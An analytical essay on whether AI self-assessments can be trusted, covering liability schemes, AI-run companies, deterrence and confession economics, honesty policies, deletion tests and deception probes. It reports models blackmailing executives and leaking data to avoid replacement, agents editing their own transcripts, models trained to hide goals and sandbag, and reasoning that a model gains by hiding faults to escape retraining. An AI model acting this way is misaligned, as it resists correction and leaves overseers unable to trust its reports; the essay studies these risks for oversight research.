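Boeing had already agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement over misleading the FAA when, in November 2025, a judge let the Justice Department drop its criminal case against the company. The department had argued that a trial might end in a verdict that spared Boeing further punishment (Fortune, 2025). Under the deal, Boeing pays another $444.5 million to the families of the dead and a $243.6 million fine, and spends over $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality programs, according to The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administrations decision to drop Boeing criminal case*. The judge, who had also presided over Forkner's trial, agreed with the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

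The families' share, which no engineer could have paid, comes to about $1.3 million for each of the 346 victims. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to one victim's family, according to BSS's *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family* (2026). Attempts to hold individuals liable have been less successful. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that a Delaware court dismissed a shareholders' suit against current and former Boeing directors and officers over safety problems that preceded a door plug blowout on an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024.

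We can't infer from one company's history how often individuals are punished in general, and even a rare penalty may frighten people. Forkner spent months facing decades in prison, and people can lose a job or a reputation without a court case. Still, Boeing's assurances turned out to be backed mostly by the company's money, which raises the question of whether an AI developer's money could back an AI's assurances in the same way.

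### Developers and operators who answer for an AI

A developer can pay compensation in the model's place if it is solvent and the law requires it to. It also has a reputation to protect. A customer who catches one copy of a model giving a false assurance has learned something about every copy, so a single failure may damage a developer's reputation more than a single engineer's failure damages an engineering firm's. But developers replace their models often and keep the brand name, so a good record may have been earned mostly by models no longer in use.

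Care is harder to transfer because it has to come from whoever can prevent the harm. The developer can improve its model before the model issues a million certificates, but can't check individual ones. The professional who uses the model, whom economists call the operator, can check each case but can't retrain the model.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents an economic model of this division of labor. (A hallucination is a confident, plausible but false output.) An expert, such as a surgeon, chooses between a safe option worth nothing to her and a risky one worth V. With probability q, conditions are bad and the risky option does harm H to a third party. The expert then also suffers a loss d, partly to her reputation, whoever pays for the harm.

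Before choosing, she can ask an AI whether conditions are good. With probability ρ, the AI's information is sound and its answer is right. Otherwise its answer is a coin toss, so it is right with probability (1 + ρ) ÷ 2 overall. After a favorable answer, Bayes' rule gives

P(bad | favorable) = (1 − ρ)q ÷ [(1 + ρ)(1 − q) + (1 − ρ)q]

Suppose q is 20% and ρ is 80%, so the chance of harm after a favorable answer is 2.7%. Let V be 2, H be 100 and d be 10. If the expert is liable, acting on the AI's answer without checking it is worth 2 − 0.027 × 110, or about −1, so she has to check it or choose the safe option. If the developer is liable, acting without checking is worth 2 − 0.027 × 10, or about 1.7, so she has little reason to check.

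Making the expert liable therefore gives her the right incentives to check and to choose, but it gives the developer no reason to invest in accuracy. Customers can't observe that investment, so the developer would invest only if it were liable. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only when her checking is critical, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough that checking is unnecessary. They also consider letting the expert avoid liability by proving that she checked, but courts would then need good evidence of what she did.

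They find that developer liability can make experts use AI less, because an expert who foresees that she won't bother to check may worry about her reputation. They also find that better technology can do harm if it stops people from checking while checking is still worthwhile, and that developers may invest less in accuracy if people become better at checking.

These results are theoretical, and no data show how large the effects are. The theory also treats the AI's errors as random, but an AI assessing its own work may lean toward approval, which would make its favorable answers less reliable than the formula implies. The AI's answers are useful even though it has no stake, because the people on either side of it have something to lose.

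Developer liability is least useful for showing that the signer believes the claim. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers whom copyright holders sue over its AI's output, and De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit the company to investing more in avoiding infringement. A promise like this does reveal what the developer expects. If a developer earns $1 per certificate and pays $1,000 for each false one, customers can infer that it expects fewer than one in a thousand to be false.

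When a developer accepts liability for its model's certificates, its promise reflects the model's average reliability, so buyers can't tell a certificate the model would have doubted if asked from one it was sure of. A human signer with something to lose hesitates over the particular case she doubts. A developer could imitate this by promising to pay more for errors in cases where its model is more confident, but this works only if the model reports its confidence accurately, so buyers would still have to trust the model's assessment of itself.

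### Licenses for the people who build AI

The legal scholar Sharma wants to restore the personal stake by giving it to the engineers. Under her proposal, only licensed engineers could build commercial AI products. They would complete standardized training, prove their competence and follow binding technical and ethical standards. A professional tribunal could hear complaints from colleagues or the public, and an engineer guilty of malpractice could lose the right to work.

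Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out for Covid-19 in 2020, some in under four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools and judged none ready for patients. Sharma thinks engineers would have hesitated if such errors had counted as malpractice. A license would also give an engineer grounds to refuse an employer's order. In her view, lawsuits against companies do less because plaintiffs struggle to prove the kind of harm that courts recognize, and a US law that shields online platforms from liability for other people's content may protect AI companies too.

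The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is young and has little agreement on standards. Sharma answers that a field comes to agree on standards by forming a profession.

The Gujarat audits raise a harder objection. Auditors there needed qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for false reports, yet 29% of their readings were false passes until someone began checking them. A license only gives its holder something to lose if the tribunal looks for errors and acts on them. It is also unclear who would sign for a system that hundreds of people helped train. A licensed engineer, like the developer, would vouch for how the model was built, which is not the same as vouching for a particular answer it gives.

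### Companies that AIs run

The discussion so far has assumed that an AI has nothing to lose and has focused on finding a human who does. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, question that assumption and propose giving AI agents something to lose.

One paper introduces the problem of counting AIs with a story in which a home assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because something has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Several models took part, some of the copies no longer exist, and nobody can say which AI did it.

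To assign liability for what AI systems do, the law would need two kinds of identification. Thin identity links each act of an AI to a human who can be held responsible for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents from one another as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the agent that did wrong.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough. They compare a world without thick identity to one in which Walmart, not the employee, is liable when an employee commits murder. Walmart can't read its employees' minds or watch them every minute, but the employee can simply choose not to kill. Likewise, a careful owner often can't foresee what an AI agent will do, and punishing the owner in those cases deters nothing.

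One argument that thick identity has to follow goals uses a pair of twins. Suppose Anna is punished whenever she or Betty misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything while Betty carries on, and only punishing both will deter them. Copies of an AI could be like either pair. If they share goals, penalizing only the copy that signed a false certificate won't deter them, because another copy can keep pursuing the same goal.

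Arbel and colleagues would let the copies sort themselves instead of trying to work out which ones share goals. They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry records its human owners, which establishes thin identity.

The owner gives an AI manager control through a digital key, and any act carried out with the key legally counts as the company's. The manager can issue limited permissions to other AIs, for example to inspect settings but not change them, or to spend up to $100. Each act leaves a record of which permission allowed it, so investigators can trace it to the company without deciding whether two copies are the same agent.

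Thick identity is supposed to follow from self-interest. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and the company holds both. If a manager gives broad permissions to an AI with different goals, that AI may spend the company's assets on those goals, or the company may lose them in court. Managers therefore have reason to share control only with AIs whose goals match their own. Companies whose managers choose badly go broke and can no longer pay for the computing their AIs run on. Those that survive should behave like single agents that courts can fine.

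An A-corp would change what an AI's certificate is worth, because the company would have assets to compensate victims, a reason to check before signing and something to lose by signing falsely. It would also settle, at least legally, who the "self" is in a self-assessment. If one copy writes a program and another copy in the same A-corp approves it, the company has certified its own work, much as Boeing did.

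Arbel and colleagues respond to the objection that they treat machines as if they had desires and fears. They say their argument requires only that an agent act in ways that tend to bring about certain results and adjust when its incentives change. They also consider the objection that an AI might behave well only until it was strong enough not to, and that an A-corp would help it gather strength. They reply that assets held openly can be monitored and seized, that a lawful route to resources makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reason to defend a legal order they profit from. This second reply is reasonable as long as courts can enforce their judgments, but the objection concerns an AI against which they no longer can.

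The third objection is that A-corps could end up owning much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that someone will receive the profits of automation in any case, possibly a few AI companies, and that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Taxing and redistributing depends on voters and governments remaining able to do so.

A more ordinary difficulty is that an A-corp can't lose more than it owns, and Arbel and colleagues would by default protect the owners' other wealth. Suppose an A-corp with $200,000 earns $5,000 by certifying a bridge design whose failure would cost $50 million. By the earlier formula, if every failure comes to light, its signature shows only that it puts the chance of failure below 2.5%. If it had to pay the full cost, the signature would show that it puts the chance below 0.01%. Customers could refuse to deal with companies that have too little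 money, and courts can already make owners pay when a company is badly underfunded. Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability if experience showed the need, but that would again put the risk on the human owners, who often can't foresee what their agents will do.

The owners can also reduce what the AI has to lose by withdrawing money. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner who doesn't share the AI's goals might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. They think a sensible owner would let a successful AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. If the owner doesn't, a fine takes only money the AI would never have received.

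A company's losses may also fail to deter the copy that signs. Boeing lost billions of dollars, but the people who had kept quiet about MCAS did not bear those losses. An instance that reviews one program and then disappears may have no interest in the A-corp's future. Its manager would have to monitor it, as Boeing's managers were supposed to monitor their engineers, and the manager may be a copy of the same model with the same blind spots.

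## Whether penalties or rewards can make an AI report honestly

An AI-run company with money in the bank would have something to lose, as a human engineer does, but either might still sign a false certificate if lying paid better than the truth. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of when breaking a rule doesn't pay. The expected sanction is the probability of getting caught multiplied by the size of the penalty, and a false report doesn't pay when

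p × S > G

where p is the probability of detection, S is the penalty and G is what the liar gains.

Suppose a false report brings a gain of 10 and the penalty for being caught is 100. If inspectors catch 5% of false reports, the expected penalty is 5, so lying gains 5 on average. If they catch 20%, the expected penalty is 20, so lying loses 10 on average. Honesty becomes the better choice once inspectors catch more than 10%. If they can't catch more than 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 200, but nobody can pay more than they own.

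The pollution auditors in Gujarat faced an expected sanction close to zero because the regulator barely checked them. The condition is harder to apply to an AI, because it is unclear what the sanction S would be, which copy would suffer it, and whether the model would still be in use when it was imposed.

### What an AI could lose

The easiest way to strengthen deterrence is to raise the chance of detection. A developer can keep every transcript and give a model the same case a hundred times to see how often it lies, which no regulator can do with an engineer. But a penalty deters only if whoever is tempted to lie knows about it. An auditor caught by a regulator remembers it, and her colleagues hear about it. An AI instance usually ends with its conversation, so the next instance knows about the punishment only if the developer mentions it in training or in the instructions.

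Penalties are the bigger problem. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers the usual responses to a person who abuses a position of trust: dismissal, legal penalties and social disapproval. Dismissing an AI may be expensive once a business depends on it, and a sufficiently capable one might resist. Fines and prison deter only offenders who value money and liberty, which AI agents don't by default. Disapproval works only on an agent that is sensitive to its reputation.

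Kolt, a legal scholar, also thinks that incentives often address the wrong problem. People who harm their employers often do so out of disloyalty, while an AI agent often does harm because it can't do the job, as when a customer service agent misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case. This is only partly right for certificates. Fear of a penalty makes an engineer check her work again, and an AI might also find more faults if it had a reason to spend longer checking. But no penalty will help an AI reviewer recognize a fault that it can't detect with its current weights.

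Kolt warns that giving AI systems human-like interests to make the penalties work might backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and one that cared about its liberty would have a reason to resist shutdown. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that this would create "the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve".

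Other penalties don't rely on money or prison. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) includes several. A system that is still learning can lose points when a monitor detects misconduct. With a language model, the operator can reject the output and demand another under stricter rules, lower the agent's score so that it gets fewer valuable transactions, or cut it off from other agents. The operator can also penalize repeat offenses more harshly.

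These penalties work in two ways. Taking away points during training changes the model's weights so that it becomes less likely to repeat what it did, and this can work whether or not the model minds losing points. Exclusion and lower scores don't change the weights, so they deter only an agent that wants the work it would miss.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes social sanctions among AI agents, modeled on a hunting band that punished an accomplished hunter, Cephu, through its everyday dealings with him until he rejoined the group. An agent that saw a breach would report it, and once someone verified it, other agents would limit their dealings with the offender until it made amends. Nobody knows whether disapproval changes an AI agent's later behavior, and any effect may differ between an agent that coordinates others and one that exists for a single task.

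Penalties are harder to target when a model runs as many copies. Arbel and colleagues point out that if all the instances share the same goals, ending one conversation hardly counts as a shutdown. To threaten something all the copies would lose, the developer would have to withdraw the whole model, which it will rarely do over one false certificate. The model therefore faces a likely penalty that is tiny and a large one that is very improbable.

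Withdrawal also deters a model less as it gets older. Suppose a model loses 10 for each month of service that withdrawal takes away. A model with ten months left would lose 100, so at a 20% chance of detection the expected sanction is 20, which outweighs a gain of 10 from a false report. With three months left, the expected sanction is 6, less than the gain. Engineers near retirement also have less to fear than their younger colleagues, but they still have savings and a reputation to protect.

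### Agents that respond to threats

Arbel and colleagues are more optimistic than Kolt about penalties. They argue that AI agents are useful because they pursue goals and adjust when something gets in the way. For example, an agent that finds a computer too slow for its tools moves the work to the cloud. A fine is another such obstacle, and it works if it sets back the agent's goal and the agent knows about it. The researchers note that even bacteria change course in response to nutrients and toxins.

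For readers who doubt this, they built an interactive simulation in which real language models face changing legal incentives, and they report that the models adapt when the expected payoffs shift, even in unfamiliar situations. This establishes less than their argument needs. A model that reads about a fine and chooses the cheaper course has shown that it can work out what a sensible agent would do, but not that it would give up something it was pursuing to avoid a penalty on itself. Choosing a lawful action in a scenario is also different from admitting to an unlawful one.

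The disagreement with Kolt depends largely on how long an agent's goals last. An agent that runs an online shop for a year needs money next month, so a fine would disrupt its plans even if it doesn't care about money for its own sake. An instance asked whether a program is sound has nothing to spend money on. Most self-assessments today are of the second kind.

There is better evidence that models can react to the threat of replacement, but their reaction is not the one deterrence requires. In 2025 Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, put leading models into simulated companies where they faced replacement or a conflict between their goals and the company's. Some models tried blackmail, such as by threatening to expose an executive's affair, and some leaked sensitive information. In one extreme version, models took steps that would foreseeably have killed a person if the situation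 had been real.

The researchers designed these simulations to produce conflicts, so the results don't show how often such behavior would occur in ordinary use, and developers have since replaced the models. Still, the results partly support both sides. The models acted as though replacement mattered, as Arbel and colleagues would expect. But deterrence assumes that the only way to escape the penalty is to behave well, and some models acted against the person about to impose it. That is close to Kolt's warning about agents that value their own freedom.

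### Why admitting a fault can cost more than hiding it

The sanctions most readily available against an AI are retraining and replacement, and an honest report may lead to either. If a model admits that it would deceive its users under certain conditions, a responsible developer will retrain it or stop using it. Penalties are supposed to make a false report worse for the model than a true one, but here the true report may be worse.

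Human institutions have a similar problem, since people who confess expose themselves to punishment, and they deal with it partly by punishing confessed offenses less. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much less. In their model, an authority examines people with probability p and imposes a sanction s on anyone it finds to have done a harmful act. Someone who has done the act can instead report it and pay a smaller sanction r, with certainty. Such a person reports when

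r ≤ p × s

If the penalty for being caught is 100 and the chance of examination is 20%, people report themselves when the penalty for confessing is 20 or less. If the authority sets the penalty for confessing at exactly 20, the same people offend as before, because each still expects to lose 20, and the authority no longer has to spend anything on examining those who confess. A much lower penalty for confessing would also bring in confessions, but more people would offend.

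When a developer retrains or withdraws a model whether it confesses or gets caught, the penalties r and s are equal. The condition for reporting then holds only if detection is certain, so a model that wanted to continue unchanged would hide the fault at any lower detection rate. In the example, admitting the fault brings a penalty of 100, while hiding it brings an average penalty of 20.

A regulator can lower r by waiving part of a fine, since the fine exists mainly to deter. Retraining exists to remove the fault, so a developer that learned its model might sabotage important work couldn't sensibly reward the model's honesty by leaving it unchanged. Keeping a copy of the weights after withdrawing a model makes the loss less final, and Arbel and colleagues report that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models had tried to avoid shutdown. But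 preserving the weights softens the consequences of getting caught as much as those of confessing, so it doesn't make confession the better choice.

An AI model's incentive to hide a fault is greatest for the faults its developer would most like to know about. If a model has aims its developer would reject, reporting them could lead the developer to retrain or replace it, and the resulting model would pursue something else. A model that is bad at arithmetic has no obvious reason to hide it, because retraining would help it do whatever it is trying to do.

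This reasoning applies only to a model that has aims beyond the conversation, understands what an admission would lead to, and wants to avoid that. Many models may not fit this description. Claude Mythos 5 was somewhat more candid about its attack when asked in a private note, which is slight evidence that the consequences of an admission matter.

### Paying for an admission

If the developer can't spare the model the retraining, the developer could compensate it in some other way. Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes in *Being honest with AIs* that developers promise to compensate AIs for harm they suffer as a result of helping people. His example is a model that provides evidence of its own misalignment and is then withdrawn, even though it would have preferred to stay in use.

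Kaplow and Shavell's condition gives the size of the reward. If the developer gives a reward of C for admitting misconduct, the net penalty for an admission is 100 − C. That has to be 20 or less, so C must be at least 80. But if C is more than 90, a model that gains 10 from misconduct and then confesses ends up ahead. A reward between 80 and 90 encourages confession without encouraging misconduct.

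Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* gives an example of the danger. A developer that offered $5,000 for each piece of verifiable evidence of past scheming might encourage a model to scheme and save the evidence to sell. This matters less for faults the model didn't choose. Nobody needs to deter a model from having aims that training gave it, so a developer could be generous when the model admits to them.

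Paying for confessions can also encourage false ones. In Kaplow and Shavell's economic model, no innocent person confesses, because confessing always brings a penalty. But a harmless AI that wanted the payment and didn't mind being withdrawn would have a reason to invent a fault. Partly for this reason, Finnveden would like admissions to come with evidence that people can evaluate.

It is also unclear what reward to offer a model. Finnveden suggests computing time that the model could use as it liked, or money for causes it chose. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether letting Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want would stop it from lying to them. In one version, the objection came with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. Claude took the offer more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated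 $4,000.

The money changed the model's behavior no more than an offer to pass its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. So the chance to be heard by someone who could act on the objection may have mattered more than the payment, at least for this model, which is now old. A clear channel for objections, like the one congressional staff wanted for Boeing's representatives, costs a developer very little and, unlike a large payment, gives the model no reason to misbehave first.

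Asking the models what they want doesn't settle the matter. When a reporter for Transformer asked Claude Opus 4.8 what it would like from a deal, the model said that "even the AI you asked can't certify its own wants" and that it couldn't tell whether its answer reflected anything real.

### Offers that an AI has reason to doubt

A payment changes behavior only if the recipient expects to receive it. If a model thinks an offer has a one in ten chance of being genuine, the payment must be 800 to have an expected value of 80. But raising the payment to allow for this doubt would give a model that did believe the offer a strong reason to misbehave and then confess.

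Models have good reason to doubt offers of rewards for honest reporting. Researchers routinely place them in invented situations without telling them, including situations that test whether they will reveal something. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, so AIs will be wary. The developer also chooses most of what the model reads, so a dishonest developer could copy anything an honest one did to prove its good faith, and the model would see the same thing in both cases. A human informant, by contrast, can consult a lawyer or find out whether the previous informant was paid.

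Finnveden's other two proposals are meant to make offers easier to believe. In the first, developers would stop faking situations in which they might one day want to negotiate for real, such as offering a model something for evidence of its misalignment or for not underperforming on a test. There would be fewer false offers, so a model would have more reason to believe an offer it received. However, researchers could no longer run some useful experiments.

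In the second, a developer would choose a string of characters, an "honesty string", and never lie to a model when that string is present. Finnveden considered a cryptographic signature instead, but knows of no scheme that a language model could verify without outside tools, which somebody could tamper with.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into a policy that a company could adopt. Forethought, a research organization, presents it as a rough research note. The main rules are these:

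- **Marked messages.** The company doesn't intentionally deceive a model with any statement between a designated pair of "honesty tags". Only a few administrators can use the tags, and filters remove them from everyone else's messages.
- **Exceptions.** False statements may appear between tags in the text that models learn from at the first stage of training, so that they can also read frank discussions of the policy. The company may also test a model with false tagged statements if the model has to withstand any possible input and nobody can filter the tags out, but it must first train that model not to trust them.
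- **Unmarked messages.** The company makes sure that the models it releases understand the policy. It makes no deceptive offers of cooperation to versions that don't know about the policy or are confused about it, apart from a similar exception for testing.
- **Records.** A compliance officer reviews every use of the tags and publishes a report each quarter. The company doesn't remove examples of its own violations from the training text.
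- **Compensation.** The company saves the weights of released models, along with the prompts from situations in which it deceived them, so that it could compensate them later.

The records are the most useful part. A dishonest company could copy the tags in an afternoon, but it would find it harder to fabricate years of public argument about the policy, whistleblower complaints and internal messages admitting to violations. Forethought thinks it plausible that advanced models could tell real discussions from synthetic ones, or would doubt that a company would bother to fake them. That is a guess, and the testing exception gives a suspicious model another reason to hesitate.

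The promise to pay is weaker than the promise not to lie, and an AI probably should not count on being paid. Under the draft, the company "intends" to compensate AIs if it can do so without significantly harming its other interests. It makes no firm commitment because nobody has worked out the details. Forethought doesn't know whether the company would compensate the weights, one instance with its prompt, or a larger system made of many instances.

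Even an offer that the developer honored might be a bad one for the AI. Peter Salib, who co-wrote the proposal for AI-run companies, told the publication Transformer that a model admitting to being dangerous gives its developer reason to modify it or keep it out of use, and so loses whatever it might have achieved. But he also thinks an AI with no cooperative options is left only with uncooperative ones.

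### Whether an AI would keep its side

The AI might cheat too. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two reasons to expect this. First, people keep promises partly because evolution gave them a distaste for cheating, a shortcut that served them well in small groups where reputation mattered. Training is a different process and is unlikely to produce the same instinct. Second, an AI far more capable than people would have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish it for cheating.

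The essay's main example is a bargain in which people let an AI become superintelligent in exchange for a share of what it later gains. The AI might make the promise sincerely and still not keep it, much as adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. But according to the essay, weaker AIs, especially ones trained to talk like honorable people, may keep their deals.

The objection that an AI might not keep its side of a bargain is strong when the AI performs last. It is weak when a developer pays for an admission, because the AI hands over the evidence before it is paid and so bears most of the risk of betrayal. Deals in which a model promises to work hard on safety research, or not to underperform, fall somewhere in between, because people can check some of the work as it comes in but may not notice what the model held back.

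The essay also describes a way for two parties to trust each other without honor or punishment. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where its authors work, wrote a program called FairBot that reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. The method works only if each party can read and understand the other's mind, and people can't yet read an AI's mind well enough to predict what it would do after becoming much more capable.

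### Threatening to delete a model

A threat could be used to find out whether a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues aims its developers don't share, instead of to make it behave well. Guive's *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion* proposes training a model, telling it that its weights will soon be deleted, and being willing to delete them. Trying to escape or bargain would be evidence that the model is scheming, and accepting deletion would be evidence that it isn't.

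The idea addresses a weakness of ordinary tests. A schemer that expects to stay in use can behave well for now and wait for a better opportunity. If it is about to be deleted, it faces the largest possible penalty and can no longer avoid it by hiding, so it has to act or lose everything.

A model that quietly accepted a threat might still be scheming. It might not believe the threat, since developers have misled models so often. It might judge that an escape would almost certainly fail, or expect a later model to pursue the same aims. Offering a schemer something for an honest admission would give it a better reason to speak up, but developers would again have to make the offer believable.

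The proposal also conflicts with policies meant to build trust. A developer that has promised to preserve its models' weights can't credibly threaten to delete them, and a developer that carries out the threat gives later models a reason to fear it. The blackmail experiments also suggest that a model might resist in ways the researchers hadn't prepared for. The test therefore makes most sense for models too weak to do much damage, but scheming matters least in those models.

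### An AI that follows rules without threats

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey rules mainly because they regard the authority as legitimate, rather than because the expected sanction exceeds the gain. Sanctions can even increase the behavior they punish. When daycare centers studied by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini began fining parents for late pickups, more parents came late, because they treated the fine as the price of permission. An AI might treat a penalty for false reports in the same way. If 5% of lies are detected and each detected lie incurs a penalty of 100, the average penalty is 5 per lie.

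*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compares deterrence, legitimacy and social norms as possible explanations of how language models behave, which earlier research had not done systematically. If models respond mostly to how legitimate a rule seems, developers might do more to encourage honest reports by explaining why they are needed than by setting penalties.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) observes that AI agents in practice either comply with the law or break it, whether or not they can be held liable. He describes legal alignment, the approach of designing AI systems to follow legal rules and respect the values behind them. He sees obstacles to this, since lawmakers did not have such agents in mind and the agents may come to influence the rules that govern them.

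Applied to self-assessment, this would mean a model that reports its faults because it is honest, including a fault that will lead to its retraining. It would confess even if that meant losing 100 and keeping quiet meant losing only 20. It would need no payment, and its honesty wouldn't depend on whether it believed the developer's promises. That is a better outcome than a well-designed system of penalties could produce, but anyone who relies on the model's report has to be right about its character.

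With people, sanctions make up for some mistakes about character. Suppose 5 of 100 engineers would sign a false certificate if they thought they could get away with it, and the fear of losing their licenses stops 4 of them. An employer who can't identify those 5 still gets honest signatures from 99 engineers, compared with 95 without the sanctions.

A model's copies don't always act alike, but training gave them all the same character. If a developer is 95% confident that its model is honest, the remaining 5% is the chance that the model is dishonest wherever people use it, with no fear of punishment to restrain any copy, rather than the share of copies that are dishonest.

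## Whether reading an AI's internals can check what it says about itself

An employer can judge an engineer's honesty by asking her former colleagues and looking at her record. Developers can also study a model's past conduct, but they can record the calculations that produced a statement and search them for signs of lying as well. If this worked well enough, nobody would need to threaten or pay a model before trusting its report. Research from 2026 suggests that this method works surprisingly well on some lies and not at all on others.

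### What an inspector can see

A model's weights are the most complete record of it, but they are also the hardest to read because even a medium-sized model has tens of billions of them. Nobody can find a hidden aim by looking through them.

The internal activity is more useful. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for each token, called its activations. A developer can save these lists, and can also return the model to the moment before it answered, insert a different answer and see how the activations change. Nobody can do this with an engineer who has just certified their own work.

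Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this text has been so informative. In the usual design, information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text. A model can do short reasoning within its layers, but for a long enough chain of steps, it has to write something down and read it back.

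Anyone can read that text, but the model writes it, so it is partly another statement by the model about itself. During OpenAI's July incident, some agents studied how to edit their own transcripts. METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a post on a personal blog, Henry (2026) notes that the words "activation" and "interpretability" appear nowhere in METR's 91-page report on that incident or in OpenAI's 51-page report. As far as the reports show, nobody examined the main model's internals. Henry thinks this was partly because the tools for reading such long episodes are immature. Only someone who has a model's weights can look inside it, so a customer who relies on the model's word usually has to rely on the developer's account of its internals as well.

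### How a probe reaches a verdict

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property, such as "this statement is false", from a model's activations. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on what they believe is the largest collection of examples of deception so far. Their method works like this:

1. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the speaker should have known was false. Most start from an ordinary conversation with an honest or dishonest answer, then add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No".
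2. They ran the model over each transcript and saved its activations at six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the way through the stack.
3. They trained the probe to tell the two kinds of transcript apart.
4. To check a new statement, they ask the model something like "Did you respond truthfully?" They insert "Yes." as its reply and take the probe's score, then do the same with "No." and subtract. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out.
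5. They compare the result with a threshold, which they can set so that, for example, only 2% of honest statements exceed it.

The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation h by a coefficient w, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

With activations of 2 and −1, coefficients of 0.8 and 0.5, and a constant of −0.6, the total is 0.5 and the score is 0.62. Training adjusts the coefficients until lies tend to score high and honest statements low. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend more elaborate probes that read many tokens and layers together.

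Recall is the share of lies that score above the threshold. A probe with 94% recall lets 6% of lies through, which is its false-pass rate. AUC, which Khullar and colleagues called AUROC and used for patches, is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. It doesn't depend on the threshold.

In most of the training examples, a careful reader could spot the lie from the transcript, for instance because a tool returned one result and the model reported another. Lies in self-assessments are harder to spot. Two models might deny in the same words that they are promoting a product when only one of them is lying. A reader couldn't tell which from the text, so the probe has to detect something in the model's internals that the text doesn't show.

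### What the polygraph achieved

The nearest human equivalent to reading an AI's internals is the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily signals while a person answers questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews the evidence, mainly to judge whether the method can find spies among government employees.

The polygraph did much better than chance. Its median score on the Council's accuracy index, which is comparable to AUC, was 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data and 0.89 across seven from real investigations. But among studies that wrongly failed about 10% of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%.

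The National Research Council thought that even these figures overstated how well the polygraph works in practice. People in laboratory studies usually lied about a recent, clearly defined mock crime and had little to lose. Studies of real cases relied on those in which the truth eventually came out, and a failed test may have helped to reveal it. Medical tests also tend to do worse in general use than in early studies. In addition, a truthful person who fears being disbelieved may react much as a liar does, and a liar may learn to control those reactions.

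Screening has the further problem that very few of the people tested are lying. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed an accuracy of 0.90, which it considered generous. A test sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. A test set to fail only 39 loyal employees would miss 8 of the spies. In 2006 the Department of Energy stopped using polygraphs to screen people without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

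### The same denial from honest and lying models

To test probes on self-reports, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. All eight were versions of Qwen3.6-27B trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it when asked. The researchers asked each model about its own goal, where a denial was a lie, and about goals it didn't have, where a denial was honest. They removed the models' written reasoning so that the probe couldn't pick up on a confession in it.

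| What the model did and denied doing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Five organisms, which dodged requests that might harm animals, flattered Anthropic researchers, invented citations, promoted themselves, or steered business customers to a fictional company called Bird Labs | 90.4% to 99.7% |
| Assumed that the user was male | 83% |
| Assumed that the user was female | 81% |
| Deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English | 63% |

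The probe did best on the Bird Labs organism, where it caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 2% of the honest ones. In the Council's population of 10,000, which includes 10 liars, those rates would mean catching about 9 liars and raising about 200 false alarms. Roughly one alarm in 22 would be real, compared with about one in 200 for the sensitive polygraph test.

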